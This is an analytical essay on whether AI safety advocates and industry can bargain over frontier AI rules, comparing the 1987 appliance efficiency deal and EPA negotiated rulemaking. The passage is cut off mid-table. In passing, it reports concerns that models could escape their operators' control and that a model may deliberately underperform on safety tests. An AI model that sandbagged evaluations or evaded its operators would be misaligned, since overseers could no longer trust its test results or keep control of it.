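# Negotiating AI safety rules: can safety advocates and industry agree on measurable risk reduction without hampering innovation?

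## Who is bargaining, what each side wants, and when a deal is possible

AI safety rules are the laws and voluntary commitments meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. People worry that such models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or escape their operators' control. Other rules deal with everyday harms such as fraud, discrimination and damage to children. Since 2024, safety advocates, companies and lawmakers have bargained over both kinds of rules in several US states, Washington, D.C., and Brussels.

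*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding US state bills failed, while those closer to existing company practice became law. The common core is a safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it assesses and handles severe risks from its models. People still disagree about how much such rules reduce the danger and what they cost.

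### The parties and their interests

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, mostly want one predictable national rulebook. They also want to keep control of decisions about their own models, which is how CSIS explains their preference for flexible frameworks. They differ on how strict the rules should be. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviews provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI proposed that Congress override state frontier AI laws and that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. Eight days later Anthropic asked for stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei,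 called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can with aircraft.

The safety motive here may be sincere and still coincide with a commercial one. Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company profits from a rule that it can afford to follow and its challengers cannot.

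Smaller firms and their investors fear that outcome most. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that large incumbents can absorb compliance costs and startups cannot. The firm, which speaks for what it calls "Little Tech", wants Congress to govern how companies develop models and states to punish harmful uses. It also wants a federal technical office to test models for dangerous capabilities. But the disclosures it would accept from developers cover matters such as who built a model, when, and for what uses, and do not include safety tests. The worry about compliance costs has some basis, even though legal thresholds are supposed to spare small firms. Khan describes audits and pre-release tests as a tollbooth that a startup meets just as it reaches the frontier, so the burden depends on where lawmakers put the threshold and who pays.

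Groups concerned with catastrophic risk all want to lower the chance of disaster, and they have no products whose launch a rule could delay. Some would make concessions to get better rules, while others think the usual rules are irrelevant.

Consumer and labour groups care more about harms that are already happening, so they are at odds with a bargain that covers only catastrophe. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs out of its definition of safety. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed labour unions and consumer advocates among the draft's opponents.

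States want to keep their power to regulate AI. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject a ban on state AI laws, arguing that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*). State lawmakers also hope their statutes will become national standards by default while Congress does nothing, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) in *The State of State AI Law*.

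National governments have to weigh public safety against growth and rivalry with other countries. The Trump administration has prioritized staying ahead of China. Its March 2026 legislative framework would shield developers from lawsuits and create no new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The administration grew more worried after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The European Union uses a broader idea of harm that includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

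### What the parties trade

The largest issue under negotiation in the United States is preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. a16z's *Preemption Explained* says that preemption rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. The Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes it from a moratorium, which pauses the states' power without necessarily setting a federal standard. The think tank prefers partial preemption modeled on the Clean Air Act, where the federal standard is a minimum that states may exceed. A minimum gives companies less than they want, because states could still adopt fifty different sets of stricter rules.

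Liability is the other large item. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and an early version of New York's frontier bill contained something close to one. According to an article in Lawfare, the bill would have required large developers to have "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage, and it would have let the state attorney general sue for $10 million to $30 million. A private right of action goes further by letting harmed individuals, and not only the government, sue under a law. Companies resist it because they cannot predict how many people will sue, or over what.

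A safe harbour benefits companies by protecting them from liability or penalties if they meet a stated standard, which replaces an open-ended legal risk with a list of tasks. Its value to the public depends on whether those tasks make anyone safer. OpenAI's blueprint accepted liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbour, though Khan found the idea stated as a single principle, with no workable standard. The a16z roadmap proposes a milder protection, under which judges in negligence cases would take good-faith safeguards into account.

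### Three views of bargaining

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest case that a bargain is possible. Charlie Bullock, who studies catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI, was writing about the June draft bill in Congress. Its Republican sponsor had dropped his opposition to substantial federal duties, and its Democratic sponsor had accepted broad preemption of state law. Bullock thought the federal half was the best yet proposed, but that the draft as a whole was harmful as written because it would override state laws on subjects such as child safety without replacing them. He proposes "one-to-one preemption", which he calls "a very reasonable compromise". Congress would preempt only state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for frontier models, and would replace them with stronger federal rules on the same subjects.

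Bullock argues against waiting partly because a federal regulator needs years to build expertise, and because officials improvise without a statute. They did so on June 12, 2026, when the administration used export controls in a way that in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. He also admits that the main danger of an early deal is that a modest law might lock in 2026's ideas while the models keep improving.

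People who want lighter rules also see room for a deal. Juan Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a presidential veto to push a Congress that favours heavy regulation towards milder rules. Andy Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption cannot pass without votes from both parties.

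Others think that any rule the industry would agree to is too weak for the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, compares four possible paths in its *Summary* (2026). On the "light-touch" path, governments leave the main decisions to the companies. MIRI judges this "much too dangerous to constitute a viable path forward" because it does nothing about loss of control. MIRI also has limited confidence in tests, because a model may deliberately underperform on them. It advocates a lasting global halt to frontier development. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* similarly argues that policies that do not directly target superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "will predictably fail" against the worst risks.

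If MIRI's forecast is right, an audit law would do almost nothing for safety, and the halt needed for safety would end a frontier developer's main business. Even so, others might sign on to MIRI's fallback, which it calls an "off switch". This is the legal and technical means to monitor advanced chips and stop dangerous projects, and countries could build it before they agree on whether to use it. Amodei disagrees with MIRI partly about timing. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, perhaps soon, and would then need harsher rules than those he proposes now. Nobody has settled whether weak laws help on balance. They can reveal dangers and train regulators, but they can also let politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem.

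Opponents of the rules argue that the risk does not justify the burden. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2025 for judging state and local AI rules by opportunity cost, the value of what people would otherwise have made. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer told Congress that a "confusing patchwork" of state proposals threatened the uniformity that had helped the early internet grow. He could cite Colorado's governor, who had asked Congress to preempt a law his own state had passed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, doubts the danger itself and said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

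*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline AI companies and would reject a system of government approvals. That position is hard to reconcile with the White House framework of March 2026, which includes a shield against lawsuits. The patchwork argument is stronger against the hundreds of state bills on all kinds of AI use than against the frontier laws. The California and New York frontier laws apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, and Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs.

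### When a deal is possible

A party's outside option is what it expects to get without a deal. The better that option is, the less the party will concede. The zone of agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to its outside option, and it can be empty. Parties can sometimes create a zone of agreement by trading across issues they value differently. American appliance makers and energy-efficiency advocates did this in the 1980s, when the makers accepted national standards in exchange for preemption of state standards.

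In a hypothetical example, industry gains 8 points from preemption and loses 3 from mandatory audits. Safety groups gain 6 from audits and lose 4 from preemption.

| Outcome | Industry | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption alone | +8 | −4 |
| Audits alone | −3 | +6 |
| Both together | +5 | +2 |

Each side would reject the other's demand on its own, but both gain from the package. Suppose industry thinks it has a 70% chance of getting preemption without giving anything up. Holding out is then worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, more than the 5 it would get from the package, so it refuses. It accepts only if it thinks the chance is below 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. A failed vote on preemption can therefore change whether industry accepts a deal. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, which ought to have lowered anyone's estimate of the chance of free preemption.

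Safety groups also have an alternative to a federal deal, because states may impose audits on their own, as Illinois did in 2026. If the groups put the chance of getting audits this way above one in three, they too do better by waiting (6 × ⅓ = 2). Suppose they put it at 50%, which is worth 3 points, while industry still believes in its 70%. Together the two sides now want 8.6 points from a package that creates 7, so no division of the points can satisfy both. The talks then fail even though at least one side is too optimistic, since free preemption would wipe out the state audits and the two chances cannot add up to more than 100%.

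The table also leaves out other groups. A consumer group that loses 4 points from preemption and gains only 1 from audits of catastrophic risk ends up 3 points worse off, so it has good reason to oppose a deal that the other two parties like. Negotiators can add issues to win over more parties. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was discussing such a trade with Congress, in which it would support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes in return for preemption of some state AI laws.

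Timing can prevent a trade that would otherwise benefit both sides. Preemption can take effect at once, but audits need test methods and trained assessors, and Khan found that OpenAI's blueprint depended on methods and assessors that did not yet exist. If safety groups doubt that the audits will ever work, they must discount the 6 points, and if they put the chance of success below two in three, the package leaves them worse off than no deal. A deal needs a measure that both sides trust, because safety groups will make concessions only if they can check that risk has fallen, and companies will accept a duty only if they can tell when they have met it.

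### Four settings for a deal

Legislation can bring the biggest gains, including preemption and new rights to sue. But it needs a majority of lawmakers and usually the signature of a president or governor, so a small group of opponents can often block it, and a bad compromise is hard to undo.

After a statute passes, a regulator fills in the details through rulemaking. Bullock thinks this step matters more than it sounds. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the law doesn't explicitly empower any agency to define them. Developers also pay the auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency with rulemaking power could license auditors, set minimum requirements and police conflicts of interest. It would also have to publish its proposals, take comments and give reasons for each change. Khan values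 that procedure because it gives companies some predictability and makes it harder for them to capture the regulator.

A code of practice is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with a law. The European Union uses one for general-purpose AI. Its AI Act states the duties of frontier developers in broad terms, and the code turns them into specific measures, so the bargaining moves to the wording of the code. For example, the Act leaves outside evaluation of models optional, but the code requires it, with exceptions.

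Voluntary standards are not legally binding and are the easiest to agree on. Before a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments and AI companies agreed on a set of safety commitments, which 20 companies signed. These commitments are among the lightest of the nine frameworks in the CSIS comparison. An independent tracker later graded the signatories on how well they had kept them. Anthropic got a B minus, and the other leading labs got a C or worse.

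## Appliance efficiency in the United States: national standards in exchange for preemption

In 1986, American appliance manufacturers wrote a bill with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had twice sued the government over efficiency rules. Until then, the two sides had argued in hearings and in court but had never talked informally. Congress enacted the bill almost unchanged as the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987. Manufacturers accepted national limits on their products' energy use, and in return states lost most of their power to set their own limits.

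### How the two sides came to negotiate

California acted first, with a 1974 law that created a state energy commission with the power to set appliance standards, partly because of environmental concerns about where to build new power plants. In 1975 Congress created a program of voluntary targets to cut the energy use of new appliances by an average of 20%. *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards* (Nadel and Goldstein, 1996), the fullest account of the period, reports that California and other states began adopting mandatory standards before anyone could tell whether the voluntary targets worked. Manufacturers opposed all of the state standards.

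Because of the state rules, manufacturers had less reason to prefer having no federal law. When President Carter proposed mandatory federal standards, the companies used the debate in Congress to attack state regulation. The resulting 1978 law let federal standards override state ones. It also required the Department of Energy to consider how a standard would affect manufacturers, and many in the industry wrongly believed that this clause would stop the department from issuing any standards. With both provisions included, most manufacturers accepted the law. They had therefore already accepted a version of the 1986 trade, though Congress had only instructed the department to set the federal standards, and none had been issued yet.

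The Reagan administration opposed standards on ideological grounds. It asked Congress to repeal the department's authority, failed, and then delayed the final rules. NRDC sued in 1982 and won an order to issue them. The department responded in 1983 with what became known as the "no-standard standard". The 1978 law allowed a standard only if it would save a significant amount of energy. The department forecast that the market would produce large savings without standards, compared that forecast with the savings from weak draft standards, and concluded that the additional savings were too small to be significant.

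Hodges (2011) explains in *Appliances, Lighting, Computers, Data Centers, and Computer Servers* that a formal finding that no standard was justified overrode state law just as a standard would have. Manufacturers therefore had preemption without giving up anything for it, which was better for them than any deal NRDC could have offered. NRDC's alternative to a deal was to keep suing and look for a friendlier government.

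While it challenged the no-standard standard in court, it also petitioned California in 1983 for new standards on refrigerators and central air conditioners. The state held hearings throughout 1984 and adopted strict limits in two stages. Refrigerator makers and most air-conditioner makers fought them, but Carrier supported the air-conditioner rules because it had found that its efficient models sold poorly wherever no standard existed.

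California's new limits gave other states something worth copying. Several had considered adopting its earlier standards but found little to gain, because those standards had already improved the products sold in their shops. These states also lacked the money to develop tougher standards themselves. By 1986, five other states, including New York and Florida, had rules for at least one product.

By then a federal appeals court had also struck down the no-standard standard. The judges found that the department had defined "significant" too strictly and had made "persistently pessimistic assumptions about the burdens of standards". Their ruling removed the preemption that came with the department's finding, leaving manufacturers with a growing collection of different state rules and no federal rule to override them. The court also told the department to start again on federal standards.

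The ruling helped NRDC less than one might expect. Hodges notes that the advocates still faced a long rulemaking before any federal standard could take effect, and the department running it had spent years trying to avoid the job. Their alternative was to keep winning one state at a time. NRDC could therefore do reasonably well without a deal, but only slowly. The manufacturers' prospects without one had become much worse in about three years, and the home appliance industry offered to negotiate.

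Nadel and Goldstein attribute the offer mainly to the momentum behind state standards, while Hodges gives more weight to the court ruling. Either way, manufacturers negotiated only after they could no longer have state standards preempted without accepting national ones.

### What they agreed

The negotiators reached a deal by mid-1986. They wrote the efficiency levels directly into the statute, which was unusual, and added a schedule through 2007 for the Department of Energy to consider tightening them. The law covered refrigerators, freezers, washing machines, dishwashers, air conditioners, furnaces, water heaters and several other products.

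Writing the numbers into the statute probably helped build trust. Advocates did not have to rely on a hostile department to set the first standards, and manufacturers knew exactly what they were agreeing to. The deal also avoided much of the timing problem in AI negotiations, because the 1975 law had already provided for standard ways to test appliances and the negotiators could agree on figures straight away. Some of the first limits took effect in 1988.

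In exchange, the states and advocates accepted stronger preemption. A state that wants its own standard for a covered product needs a waiver from the Department of Energy. The state has to show "unusual and compelling State or local energy interests", and the department must find that the state rule would not significantly burden making or selling the product nationally. The department's waiver page lists two petitions, one from California on the water use of washing machines and one from Massachusetts on gas furnaces. States can still regulate products that have no national standard, which is close to the one-to-one preemption that Charlie Bullock proposes for frontier AI.

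The deal had very few organized opponents, and Nadel and Goldstein describe the support as "virtually unanimous". State energy offices and consumer groups worked with NRDC, while utilities, retailers and home builders took part on the other side. Congress passed the bill in less than three months, and President Reagan signed it in the spring of 1987, although his administration had tried to end the standards program.

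### The parts that made it workable

The program depends on the government's test procedure, which by law must measure energy use over a "representative average use cycle" and not be too burdensome to carry out. Mandatory standards rely on these tests, and a manufacturer may not advertise a product's efficiency unless it has tested the product this way and reports the result fairly. The industry also runs its own certification programs, in which outside laboratories check products. A company can test whether a refrigerator complies before shipping it, and a rival or an advocacy group can repeat the test.

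When the department revises a standard, it has to choose the largest improvement that is "technologically feasible and economically justified". The second half of that phrase requires a comparison of benefits and burdens. Among other things, the department considers:

- the economic effect on manufacturers and consumers;
- the savings in running costs over the product's life, compared with any rise in its price;
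- the total energy saved;
- any loss of usefulness or performance;
- any loss of competition, as judged by the Attorney General.

As a shortcut, the law presumes that a standard is justified if the extra purchase cost is less than three times the first year's energy savings, though opponents can try to rebut this. Suppose a new limit adds $60 to the price of a refrigerator and saves its owner $25 in the first year. Three times $25 is $75, so the standard qualifies. If it saved only $15, it would not qualify, but the department could still justify it after the full comparison.

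Other provisions protect manufacturers' investments and their freedom to design products. A new standard usually takes effect three years after publication, which gives factories time to retool, and minimum gaps between revisions help companies recover the cost before the next change. The department also cannot adopt a standard that would probably make existing features, sizes, capacities or levels of reliability unavailable. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Process Rule Proposed Rule Comments* (2026), filed jointly with NRDC and other advocates, cites a 1987 Senate report to argue that Congress meant this restriction only to stop standards that would destroy the market for a product. Gas associations read it more broadly, and the disagreement has since become important for furnaces.

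The law also protects advocates by barring the department from amending a standard so that a product can use more energy or be less efficient than before. Besides locking in past gains, Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) points out, this gives a company more reason to look for cheaper ways to comply, because it can't lobby the department for a lower standard. But the department also cannot correct a standard that turns out to be too strict, so manufacturers may fight harder before one is adopted.

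### Did it save energy, and at what cost?

The average new refrigerator used 1,726 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year in 1972 and 653 in 1994, a fall of 62%. These figures come from Nadel and Goldstein, who were not neutral. Goldstein worked for NRDC, which had negotiated the deal, and Nadel worked for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), which had supported NRDC in the talks and led later ones.

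They acknowledge that rising electricity prices and utility rebates also contributed. The first federal refrigerator standard took effect only in 1990, so the 1987 law had no direct effect on refrigerators for much of the period they cover, and state standards probably account for some of the improvement. Their better evidence is that the largest gains generally came close to the dates when new standards took effect, and that efficiency barely improved in the products they plotted once the last round was in place in the early 1990s. If prices or ordinary technical progress had been the main cause, the improvement would probably have been steadier.

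ACEEE also estimated what consumers would pay in higher prices and what they would save on energy over the lifetime of the products (in billions of 1990 dollars):

| Standards | Cost | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 law | 28.3 | 67.9 | 2.4 |
| Fluorescent lamp ballasts (1988 law) | 2.7 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Department's updates to the 1987 standards | 6.0 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| Lamps (1992 law) | 17.0 | 73.0 | 4.3 |
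| Other products (1992 law) | 5.0 | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| Total | 59.0 | 191.2 | 3.2 |

The often-quoted ratio of benefits to costs, about three to one, covers the whole program, and the ratio for the original deal was somewhat lower. In 1995 the benefits were largely forecasts, though analysts tried to exclude improvements that would have happened without the standards. A study of refrigerators suggested that prices had risen less than the Department of Energy predicted.

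There is less evidence on whether standards harmed manufacturers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reviewed annual reports and financial analysts' reports on 15 manufacturers from 1987 to 1993. They found several comments that standards had raised sales and profits, and no annual report that mentioned damage. Companies write annual reports to reassure shareholders, so the lack of complaints there does not rule out lost products or delayed projects. Critics also complain about costs that a benefit-cost ratio can miss. Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that many standards had raised prices or reduced choice, performance and reliability (Lieberman (2025), in *Written Testimony of Ben Lieberman*).

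The talks also changed how the parties dealt with each other. Industry had usually gone to court over new standards, but it did not challenge the demanding 1989 refrigerator standard. Further deals followed, often after a state had acted. Massachusetts, for instance, ordered its energy office to set standards for lamps, and lamp manufacturers then negotiated national standards that became part of the 1992 law. That year, refrigerator makers themselves approached the advocates, and after two years of talks the two sides recommended cutting energy use by nearly 30% in the main types of refrigerator.

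### The first breakdown, 1994–1996

Two events in 1994 ended this period of cooperation. The Department of Energy proposed standards for eight products at once. One would in effect have replaced ordinary electric water heaters with heat pumps, and some of the supporting analysis was faulty. Then Republicans won both houses of Congress in November, and many of the new members opposed standards on principle. Some manufacturers could now hope to get rid of new standards altogether, so they had less reason to compromise.

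Opponents of the standards tried to cut the Department of Energy's budget rather than change the 1987 law. The House voted to remove almost all of the money for setting standards and to forbid any new ones, including the refrigerator standard that the industry had just negotiated. In April 1996 Congress passed a narrower measure that barred the department from proposing or issuing standards until the end of September.

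The industry was split over the campaign to weaken the program. Ballast makers led it because they feared a standard that would threaten their profitable older technology. General Electric and Maytag apparently worried that a strict standard for washing machines would favour Whirlpool, which was about to launch efficient models. Whirlpool and Carrier opposed the campaign. A trade association that signs an agreement can't stop its members from lobbying against the next standard when they have money at stake.

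States reacted quickly. California began looking into its own ballast standards in August 1995, and Florida and several others considered similar steps. But for many products they would have needed a federal waiver, which limited their options. This is a weakness of trading state powers for future federal rules, because states cannot easily resume regulating if the federal government stops. The existing federal standards did stay in force. The department rewrote its procedures to involve companies and advocates earlier, but it then fell far behind schedule and agreed to a new timetable only after states and advocates sued.

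### The air-conditioner case

The main test of the rule against weakening a standard involved central air conditioners. A seasonal ratio called SEER measures their efficiency, and a higher number means less electricity for the same cooling. The 1987 law set a minimum of 10. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the department raised it to 13, which cuts electricity use by about 23%. The Bush administration withdrew that minimum and adopted 12.

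States and environmental groups sued and won in 2004. The department argued in effect that it had weakened nothing, since 12 was stricter than the 10 then in force and manufacturers did not yet have to meet 13. The court held that the protection against weakening applies as soon as the department publishes a standard. Manufacturers eventually dropped their own challenge, and the 13 standard took effect in 2006.

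Negotiation recovered after Congress created a fast track in 2007. The department can now adopt a standard directly when a group that fairly represents the relevant points of view jointly recommends it and nobody files an adverse comment. About a third of the updated standards over two decades came from such agreements, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Agreements*.

### Attempts to weaken the standards since 2025

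The second Trump administration has gone further than its predecessors. In May 2025 the department announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, most of them efficiency standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025), the department's main legal argument is that the rule against weakening standards protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, so the department may undo any stricter level it added itself. That reading appears to conflict with the air-conditioner ruling. The department has a better case for undoing limits on water use in dishwashers and washing machines, because another appeals court has doubted that it had the power to set them.

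Those proposals were still unfinished in September 2025, but other routes have been faster. The rule against weakening standards binds the department but not Congress. On May 9, 2025, President Trump signed four resolutions that cancelled recent efficiency rules, and the department cannot simply reissue them (Solano, *A Year After DOE's Efficiency Rollback, Four Rules Are Gone for Good*). The department also withdrew a standard for electric motors that manufacturers and utilities had supported. It had signed and released the standard but not yet published it in the Federal Register (Utility Dive).

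A standard can also lose force if nobody enforces it. In March 2026 the department sued an air-conditioner company to collect a penalty. Beveridge & Diamond's *Does Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* found no public sign of any other enforcement action begun in the previous fourteen months.

Two court decisions in 2026 also went against existing standards. In June the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider its approval of the 2023 standards for home furnaces and commercial water heaters. The government had changed sides and agreed with gas associations that the department had read the protection for product features too narrowly (Holland & Knight (2026)). In August the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for states that had challenged the 2024 standards for stoves. The department had adopted the stove standards through the fast track for joint recommendations,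 so an agreement between industry and advocates did not protect the standards from a third party's legal challenge.

Congress may change the law. In February 2026 the House voted 217 to 190 for a bill that would end the duty to update standards regularly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Easing Energy-Efficient Appliance Standards Passes House* (2026) and its earlier analysis of the bill. A Senate bill from Mike Lee, which had a committee hearing on September 16, goes further. According to Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Senate Bill Would Block Efficiency Standards, Raising Families' Energy Costs* (2026), it would give the administration a legal way to weaken standards and would stop states from regulating a product even after the federal standard was gone. If so, manufacturers would have preemption without a standard, as they did in 1983.

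Manufacturers seem to want only part of this. Their main trade group, AHAM (2026), welcomed the Lee bill and argues that regular updates now bring negligible savings for many products. Advocates dispute that and estimate that the next round of standards could save a typical household about $160 a year. But when the department proposed procedures that would bind it only when tightening standards, fifteen trade associations asked it not to use the exemption to loosen standards already finalized. Companies had built product lines and tooling around those standards, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Joint Comments on DOE's Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on the "Process Rule"* (2026). Once a company has paid to comply, a sudden repeal can help competitors that haven't. The associations also asked for savings thresholds that were not "set so high as to foreclose future standards".

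### Why energy use is easier to measure than catastrophic risk

The appliance deal has lasted nearly four decades, despite these attacks, partly because both sides could check what they were getting. A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use before anyone buys it. An inefficient refrigerator does a small amount of harm every day, which adds up predictably across millions of kitchens. Because electricity has a price, the department can compare the value of the energy saved with the extra cost of the appliance. The buyer who pays that cost also usually gets the savings.

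A catastrophe caused by AI would be rare or unprecedented, so its absence is weak evidence that a rule is working. If a law cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would halve the risk, but ten years without a disaster would be about 90% likely without the law and 95% likely with it. Tests can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but estimating the probability of disaster from that result requires assumptions about who will use the model and what defences they will meet. Most of the people harmed would also not be the customers who pay for the precautions. If a refrigerator standard is too weak, people waste some electricity until the next revision, whereas a mistake about catastrophic risk may be impossible to correct.

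## Negotiated rulemaking at US agencies: what the studies found

The appliance makers and NRDC negotiated in private and then took their agreement to Congress. A federal agency can also bring opponents together itself. In negotiated rulemaking, the groups that a rule will affect try to agree on its text before the agency proposes it. Supporters expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Most of the research concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has used the procedure more than any other agency. The research gives little support to either expectation, although participants generally liked the process.

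### How the procedure works

Normally an agency drafts a rule, publishes it, collects written comments and issues a final version. Opponents may communicate only through those comments or in court. *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) traces negotiated rulemaking to a 1979 essay in which Schuck proposed that agencies set limits and let the affected groups bargain within them. Philip Harter, a Washington lawyer, turned the idea into a workable procedure in a 1982 report for a federal advisory body, the Administrative Conference of the United States. He argued that a rule backed by all the affected interests would have a political legitimacy that other rules lacked.

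The Federal Aviation Administration tried the method first, in 1983, on rest time for airline pilots. Congress gave it a clear legal basis in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, which works like this:

1. The agency identifies the interests that the rule would affect, often with help from an outside convener. It has to judge whether they are few enough, and willing enough, to agree within a fixed time.
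2. It publishes a notice with a list of proposed committee members. Anyone who feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to comment or apply for a seat.
3. The committee meets in public. It normally has at most 25 members, including at least one from the agency, and a neutral facilitator can run the meetings if the members approve.
4. The members look for a consensus, which means unanimity unless they have all agreed to a looser definition.
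5. If they succeed, they send their text to the agency, which normally proposes it as its own rule and then takes public comment as usual.

An agreement reached through negotiated rulemaking is not binding. The agency can change or drop the text, and a group can oppose a rule it helped write, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006). Judges also give a negotiated rule no extra deference.

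Harter advised agencies to negotiate only when the issues were ripe, a deadline was near and nobody had to give up something fundamental to its existence. Each party also had to expect a settlement to be better than what it could get without one. An agency that follows this advice picks disputes that probably already have a zone of agreement, which makes it harder to tell how much the procedure itself achieves.

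### The wood stove rule

After oil prices rose in the 1970s, Americans bought an estimated 7 to 8 million wood stoves in ten years. Smoke became a serious problem in places such as Missoula, Montana, where cold air traps it near the ground. New York State and NRDC sued EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate a class of often carcinogenic compounds that the stoves emitted. In the settlement, EPA agreed to propose a standard by January 1987 and finish it a year later.

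Lawyers for NRDC and for the Wood Heating Alliance, the industry's trade group, each suggested negotiating. Several states had set different limits and others were considering limits, so manufacturers wanted a national limit strict enough to satisfy the states. NRDC could go back to court, but that would take time. EPA had to issue a rule whether or not anyone agreed, and opponents could easily attack a rushed one. State regulators wanted cleaner stoves that were cheap enough that households would replace their old, dirty ones.

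The committee held six monthly meetings between March and August 1986. EPA, NRDC, the trade group and state regulators took part, and the organisers also sought out testing laboratories, makers of catalytic combustors and a consumer federation. EPA had decided in advance that some matters were not negotiable, including the schedule and the choice of pollutant. That left many technical questions, such as how to sample the smoke, how fast the fire should burn during a test, and how to adjust for altitude.

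The resulting rule limited particulates, the fine particles in smoke, to 7.5 grams an hour for ordinary stoves and 4.1 grams an hour for catalytic stoves, according to the Alliance for Green Heat, which promotes cleaner wood heating. Catalytic stoves pass their smoke through a coated element that burns more of it.

Manufacturers accepted a national limit that EPA expected to put many small firms out of business, in return for a single federal standard and time to sell their existing stock. Every party except EPA promised not to challenge a final rule that matched the agreement, so NRDC gave up the chance to press for a stricter limit in court. EPA let the committee help design the certification and auditing procedures, which it had at first meant to decide alone. The states gave up little because, unlike the appliance deal, the rule did not preempt stricter state limits. The industry was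 therefore relying on the states to be satisfied with the federal standard.

The negotiation succeeded by the usual measures. EPA issued the rule in February 1988, about two years after announcing the talks, and nobody appears to have challenged it in court. EPA calculated that buyers would save more on firewood and chimney cleaning than the cleaner stoves cost them. Years later, a clean-heating advocate wrote in Biodiesel Magazine's *Wood Stoves and Washington Lobbyists* that most people in the industry acknowledge that the rule saved it from a patchwork of state laws.

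The standard became outdated, however. During the talks, an EPA official had described a review every four years, but EPA's history of the rule lists only one set of amendments, in 1998, before the agency revised the standards in 2015. The limit of 4.5 grams an hour that Washington State adopted in 1995 influenced the market more than the federal limit did in those years, and by the late 1990s most new stoves met the state limit.

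The 1988 rule also covered only new stoves, and wood-burning furnaces and boilers had no federal limit until 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Wood Stove / Wood Heater Regulations*. When EPA tightened the rules, the industry sued instead of cooperating as it had in 1986, and in 2020 the agency kept its new limits with only minor changes.

The laboratory test was another weakness. In a discussion paper, EPA (2016) asked for help developing methods that better reflect how people use stoves at home, without making the results too variable. According to Alliance for Green Heat, an industry representative complained at a later hearing that EPA had not tested newer stoves in homes and could not know whether the latest ones were an improvement. EPA has since brought manufacturers, regulators and laboratories together to work on a new test.

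Negotiators could agree on a standard in grams of smoke per hour because a laboratory can measure it, but how much smoke people breathe depends on how their neighbours load and run their stoves. Tests of AI models also measure harm only indirectly.

### Did negotiation save time or prevent lawsuits?

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) was the first broad review of negotiated rulemaking's record. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiations, of which they had completed 35 with final rules, abandoned 13 and not yet finished 19. The 35 rules made up less than one in a thousand of all the rules agencies issued in those years.

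The claim that negotiation saved time came largely from an earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, which found that four negotiated EPA rules took 11 months less, on average, than a broad group of the agency's more substantial rules. When Coglianese looked at all 12 negotiated rules that EPA had completed, most of the saving disappeared.

| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
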